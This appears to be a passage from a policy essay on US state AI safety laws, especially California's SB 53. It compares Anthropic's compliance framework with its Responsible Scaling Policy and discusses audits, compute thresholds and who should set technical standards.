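Anthropic supported SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy.

Both documents sort dangers into levels, but Gallagher writes that the compliance framework attaches no binding safeguards to its levels, whereas the RSP of the time attached them and still included the promise to pause. The law therefore bound Anthropic to follow the compliance framework, which left the company a lot of discretion, but not the RSP, which contained the detailed promises. She fears that if the developer with the strongest reputation for safety treats a law as a reason to minimise its commitments, the others will do the same.

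Anthropic explained that the RSP should describe what the company considers best practice, even where this goes beyond or differs from legal requirements. This reasoning has some merit, because a company that could be fined for missing any goal it published would set easier goals. But the arrangement also meant that Anthropic could have broken its best-known promise without violating SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks.

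Submitting the RSP under SB 53 probably wouldn't have preserved Anthropic's promise to pause. When Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, the law would have required it to publish the new version of the RSP and a justification, and it published both anyway. The law would have mattered only if Anthropic had kept the promise in writing but gone ahead with a dangerous model.

SB 53 covers subjects that version 3.0 of the RSP dropped, including nuclear and radiological weapons, and cyberattacks that an AI model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The law therefore requires Anthropic to at least describe its approach to these subjects, though its voluntary policy no longer does.

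A company also may not be able to choose which of its documents counts as its framework under SB 53. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the RSP fairly well. No court seems to have considered the question. Even if a company can choose, the ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk isn't limited to the compliance framework, so it could apply to statements in Anthropic's RSP.

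### Why the milder bills passed

Legislators did try to require more than industry was already doing. CSIS compared six state bills with the EU Code, the commitments that companies made in Seoul and a proposal by Anthropic. The strictest bills failed, while the more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. California's SB 1047, for example, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer state bills includes that requirement.

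Mandatory outside checks had a similar history. A draft of SB 53 required yearly audits. According to the California Assembly's analysis, they would have started only in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The legislature removed the audits before passing the bill. New York dropped its own audit requirement after fierce opposition.

Illinois is the exception to this pattern, having adopted audits less than a year after California gave them up. Even without it, three laws would be weak evidence of a fixed rule, especially since New York and Illinois copied much of their text from California.

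CSIS explains the similarities as "coevolution". A small number of companies, academics and campaign groups helped draft most of these rules, and many of the same people worked on both sides of the Atlantic. SB 53 states that the major developers had already established safety frameworks as an industry best practice, and cites their inconsistent reporting as a reason to make reporting mandatory.

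People in this field are closely connected. Since working on the Carnegie study, one of its writers has moved to the Californian office that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on the study, has joined OpenAI. These moves may help officials understand what they read. In Edelman's account, moves like these also spread an industry's idea of compliance to the people who are supposed to judge it.

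### Who should write the standards

Ball thinks SB 53's lack of prescribed technical standards is arguably a strength. As Gallagher summarises his argument, AI changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should take the lead. The history of dangerous-capability tests supports him. Claude Mythos Preview passed the hacking puzzles in Cybench on every attempt, so they are no longer a useful test. If a legislature had required developers to use them, developers would still be running them because the law required it.

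The one technical number in these laws, a limit of 10^26 training operations, also supports him. As of May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI had identified only three models above it, all from xAI and OpenAI. Anthropic had nevertheless written a framework for SB 53, so it evidently expected the law to apply to it. Outsiders can only estimate most models' training compute, and more efficient training could produce dangerous models that stay below the limit. California's Department of Technology must review the definition that uses this limit every year from 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change it.

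Gallagher agrees with Ball that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards. She would give the job to an outside body overseen by a public regulator, as in American accounting. She cites a proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would choose the outcomes, and private bodies, licensed and supervised by the government, would compete to develop methods of achieving them.

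Such a body could replace a test that was no longer useful without waiting for a new law. But if developers could choose among competing regulators, they would have a reason to pick a lenient one, and the government would have to notice the leniency. That would be difficult with catastrophic risks, because a lenient regulator and a strict one might both go years without a catastrophe.

Illinois has chosen a more limited form of outside checking. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the company can restrict copying and note-taking. The audit report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the company's internal controls and state what information the auditor reviewed. A similar requirement would have made QinetiQ disclose that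 it hadn't read the reports behind the Nimrod safety case it approved. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions.

An audit of this kind can show whether a company followed its framework, which outsiders now find very hard to determine, but it can't show whether the framework is any good.

Federal law may override the state requirements before the first audit. The Trump administration has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 it asked Congress to replace them with a national framework. According to Gallagher, the administration's recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.
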